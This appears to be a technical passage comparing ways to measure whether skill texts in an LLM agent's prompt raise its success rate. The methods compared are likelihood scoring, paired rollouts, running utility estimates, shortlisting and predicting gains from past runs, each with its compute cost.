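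Running many attempts in parallel makes generation more efficient and narrows the gap with scoring. We can roughly estimate the difference from ARISE's timings on eight graphics processors. Its settings imply 512 attempts per training step, which take 39.1 seconds, or about 0.6 seconds of one processor's time per attempt. Scoring ten skill texts for a question, at most 2,780 tokens in total, takes about 0.3 seconds. At that rate, scoring a full contest solution would take about 0.35 seconds. The 20 scorings in the table would then need about 7 seconds of processor time, and the 40 rollouts about 24.

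The saving is probably larger for agents, because a rollout also has to wait for the environment. In *SkillScaffold*'s customer-service benchmark, an attempt can have up to 160 interaction steps, and a second language model plays the customer. Scoring a recorded attempt needs neither the environment nor the second model.

The developer can also reuse each solution's baseline score, $\log P(\tau \mid q)$, for every candidate skill. This score is computed without a skill, so it depends only on the model, the problem and the solution. Each pair of skill and solution still needs its own pass, because a skill changes the context for every token after it. With four skills and four solutions, reusing the baselines reduces the number of passes from 32 to 20.

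### What more rollouts buy

*SkillScaffold* includes a pilot experiment on how reliable estimates from a few rollouts are. It estimated each candidate skill's success gain twice, using separate rollouts, and compared the signs of the two estimates. The signs were opposite 23% of the time with one rollout per condition, and still 16% of the time with eight. These percentages must exclude cases in which either estimate was zero, because with one rollout per condition, opposite signs can occur in at most one eighth of all cases.

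For a skill with no effect, the two estimates would disagree half the time. For one that raises the success rate from 40% to 80%, they would disagree about 24% of the time with one attempt per condition and about 5% with eight. The disagreement in the pilot fell much less than that, which suggests that many of the skills had small effects. Getting the sign wrong matters little for such skills. Xu and colleagues point out that failing to use a skill that raises success from 50% to 51% does much less harm than failing to use one that raises it to 70%.

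The pilot also counted how often the four candidates for a task all had the same estimated gain, which leaves no basis for choosing between them. The share of tied groups was 68% with five rollouts per task and 45% with 40. More rollouts cannot break every tie, since the candidates may really be equally good, or the model may always solve the task whichever skill it has.

Likelihood scores almost never tie because they are continuous, but a difference between two scores may mean nothing. To compare the two methods, suppose that true gains have a standard deviation of 15 points across skills and that success rates are near 50%. The correlation between estimated and true gains would then be:

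| Attempts per condition | Correlation with the true gain |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 0.51 |
| 32 | 0.77 |

The likelihood score that Lu and colleagues tested had a correlation of about 0.35 with measured gains, so under these assumptions it is about as informative as three attempts per condition. Paired runs keep getting more accurate as the developer adds attempts, but scoring the same solution again gives the same number. Scoring more solutions still measures whether the guidance makes known solutions more probable, which is different from whether it raises the chance of success.

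Lu and colleagues also compared the time per training step of UniSkill and Evolving-RL on ALFWorld. Evolving-RL, a similar method, tests each new skill with additional rollouts before it updates the model, and these tests took most of its measured time. UniSkill instead scores two recorded attempts with each of two skills, only four scorings in all. Its total time was lower than Evolving-RL's, even though its ordinary rollouts took longer and it also had to call a separate language model to check the skills.

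UniSkill also had a higher success rate than Evolving-RL, 98.4% against 93.0%. This is weak evidence that likelihood scores are better than rollouts for judging skills, because the two methods differ in other ways and Evolving-RL's training became unstable.

### ARISE's estimate between exact measurements

Between its exact measurements of information gain, which are 100 steps apart, ARISE uses this estimate:

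$$\widehat{IG}(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\bar r_m - \bar r_{\text{global}}\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(SR_m - SR_{\text{global}}\big).$$

Here $\bar r_m$ is the running average reward of attempts with skill $m$, $SR_m$ is their success rate, and the other two terms are the averages over all attempts. The estimate requires no forward passes.

It also doesn't show what the model would do on the same problems without the skill. For example, skill A might do nothing on easy problems, while skill B helps a lot on hard ones. If each is in the prompt for half of all attempts, the global average reward is 1.3 and the global success rate is 65%.

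| | Skill A | Skill B |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Success rate | 90% | 40% |
| ARISE's estimate | +0.375 | −0.375 |
| Success gain | 0 points | 30 points |

The estimate is positive for the useless skill and negative for the helpful one. Subtracting a global average cannot correct the ranking, because it subtracts the same amount from every skill. With ARISE's rewards, $\bar r_m$ is twice $SR_m$, so the estimate is 1.5 times the skill's success rate minus a constant, and it ranks skills by success rate alone.

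The extra point for using a skill distorts the estimate further. Suppose 65% of all attempts succeed and 73% of the successes used a skill. The global average reward is then 0.65 × 1.73 = 1.12. If a skill does nothing, attempts that use it on problems of average difficulty still succeed 65% of the time, but their average reward is 1.3, so the skill's estimate is +0.09.

Li and colleagues suggest comparing a skill's utility with its information gain. This comparison can reveal confounding by difficulty only if the gain is exact, because the estimated gain rises and falls with the same success rate as the utility.

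Computing the exact gain more often than every 100 steps may be practical. With ten cached skills and, say, 100 stored solutions, it takes 1,100 forward passes, or about 48 seconds on eight processors at the rate estimated earlier. Doing this at every step would add about 80% to the training time, which supports the decision not to. Every ten steps, it would add about 8%, and every 100 steps, less than 1%.

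ARISE could also get a better estimate from its rewards by randomly leaving the skill out of some of the eight attempts at each problem, as TrackRL does. This would take no extra rollouts, but if the skill helps, the attempts without it would succeed less often.

### Scoring fewer solutions

A developer can reduce the number of scorings by using a sample of the stored solutions. If the gain varies between solutions with a standard deviation of 3 nats, the standard error of the average is 1.5 nats with four random solutions and 0.5 with 36. Scoring every skill on the same sample helps, because some of the variation is shared by all the skills and cancels out when we compare them.

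The sample should be random. Choosing the shortest solutions would save more computation, but they may use certain methods more often, which would bias the average toward skills that recommend those methods.

*SkillScaffold*'s score for WebShop uses only one successful attempt, the fewest possible. With four candidates, this takes five scorings instead of 20, but the model gets no skill when all four unaided attempts fail, which is when it most needs help. In another run on WebShop, *SkillScaffold* used all four attempts, including failures. The model later succeeded on some tasks where every unaided attempt had failed, though it would probably have succeeded on a few of these without a skill.

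### Testing only a shortlist

Another way to save work is to pick a few promising texts with a method that takes little compute, then test only those. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Srivastava, 2026) does this with memories of long conversations. A search program finds memories that might be relevant to a question. The model then answers the question without any memory, with each memory found, and with an altered version of each. The system keeps a memory if it improves the answer and does at least as well as its altered version. For $C$ memories found, this takes $2C + 1$ answers before the final one.

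On 87 questions, this method scored 0.846 with an average of 0.94 memories in the prompt. Using the three memories most similar to the question scored almost the same, 0.839, but put nearly all of the 54 deliberately misleading memories in the prompt, while this method included none of them. The comparison favors this method because the method graded trial answers against the correct answer, which a deployed agent would not have, and used labels that marked the misleading memories as harmful. It is therefore better suited to checking a library in advance, on questions with known answers.

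Srivastava suggests reducing the computation by storing the results for reuse, testing only on high-risk questions, or running the tests with a smaller model. Using a smaller model is risky because a text that helps one model can harm another.

A shortlist also loses every useful text that the cheap method overlooks, such as the remark about the Disney+ free trial.

A developer could use likelihood scores to choose which skills to test in paired runs. With 100 candidate skills and 32 attempts per condition, testing every skill takes 3,232 rollouts. Scoring every skill on four solutions and testing only the top ten takes 404 scorings and 352 rollouts. These totals include the baseline with no skill.

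To estimate what this loses, assume that true gains are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15 points, that the scores have a correlation of 0.35 with them, and that the paired runs then identify the best skill they test. On average, the chosen skill's gain would exceed the mean gain by:

| Skills tested with paired runs | Advantage over the average skill |
|---|---|
| All 100 | 38 points |
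| The ten with the highest likelihood scores | 31 points |
| Ten at random | 23 points |

The top ten would include the best skill only about a third of the time, but they would usually include a good one. The developer would get most of the benefit with about a ninth of the rollouts.

### Predicting the gain from past pairs

Paired runs on earlier tasks can also help predict whether a skill will be useful on a new task before the model attempts it. Xu and colleagues' SkillDelta system looks for up to six similar earlier tasks that used the same skill or one from the same group. It averages their measured gains, giving more weight to the most similar tasks, and uses the skill if the average is positive. For example, three earlier tasks with gains of +1, 0 and −1 and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give a prediction of +0.3.

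The paper's limit on the prediction error has three parts: how far the earlier tasks are from the new one, how much tasks with similar wording can differ in their gains, and the noise in the measured gains. Adding tasks to the history can reduce the distance, and repeating the runs reduces the noise. Neither helps if tasks with similar wording have very different gains. The limit is too loose to guarantee anything here, because with six neighbors and one pair of runs for each, the noise part alone is 1.11 at 95% confidence, and a gain can never exceed 1.

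Xu and colleagues tested SkillDelta with three models on 4,825 tasks from five benchmarks, predicting each task from the others. Its success rate was on average 4.3 points higher than that of using skills equally often but at random. Choosing which groups of tasks should get a skill accounted for 3.7 of these points, and choosing between tasks within a group accounted for only 0.6. Choosing within groups clearly helped only on ToolQA, a benchmark of questions that require tools.

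A simpler rule, which predicts each task's gain from the plain average over all other tasks in its group, may therefore work as well. On the same records for one model, Qwen-Turbo, this rule had a higher success rate than SkillDelta on all five benchmarks, by between 0.8 and 2.2 points, but it used skills more often and saved fewer tokens.

Most of the skills in these tests were helpful, so using them every time gave a slightly higher average success rate (64.0%) than SkillDelta (63.1%). SkillDelta saved computation, however, using 20.8% fewer tokens. Asking the model whether it needed the skill did not save computation. In 14 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, the answer was yes on more than 91% of tasks, and the extra question made the total computation higher than using the skill every time.

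The savings leave out the runs needed to build the history, which took 12,690 for Qwen-Turbo. If each earlier task needs one run with the skill and one without, and each new task saves about a fifth of a run, the developer has to handle up to ten new tasks for every task in the history before the savings make up for those runs. That is realistic for a service that handles similar requests every day, but not for a model that the developer will soon replace.

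### Access to the model and keeping results current

Likelihood scoring requires the model's probability for each token in a text that the developer supplies. Developers cannot use it with a service that returns only the model's answers, but they can still use paired runs, which require only those answers. Scoring the solutions with another model would avoid the problem, but it would measure the skill's effect on that other model.

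Every measure also goes out of date when the model changes. *SkillScaffold* followed groups of training tasks on which skills had helped early in training. Later in training, the model's success rate on these tasks without a skill had risen by 29.6 points on ALFWorld and by 65.0 points on a set of simulated science experiments. Some of the rise may be due to chance, because a task was more likely to enter the group if the model's unaided attempts had been unlucky. Still, a skill can add much less once the model can solve the tasks alone.

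After a model update, the developer has to rescore the stored solutions with and without the skills. If the updated model tends to use other methods, the developer also needs new solutions, because the lower bound on the success ratio applies only to solutions that the current model writes without the skill.

### Choosing a measure

The choice depends on what the developer wants to decide and on what data already exist.

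| Purpose | Suitable measure | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that a stored text has stopped working | Running utility | Almost none | Also changes when the tasks become easier or harder |
| Track which skills help during training | Random withholding and comparison on the same problem | No extra rollouts, but some attempts go without a helpful skill | Needs many training steps |
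| Narrow down a large set of candidates | Log-likelihood gain on stored solutions | MN + N scorings | Often wrong about a single skill, and needs token probabilities |
| Confirm that a skill helps | Paired runs on new problems | (M + 1)K rollouts | Needs many runs to detect a small gain |
| Decide whether to load a skill for a new task | Average gain from past paired runs on the same group of tasks | A history of paired runs, then very little per task | Misses differences within a group |
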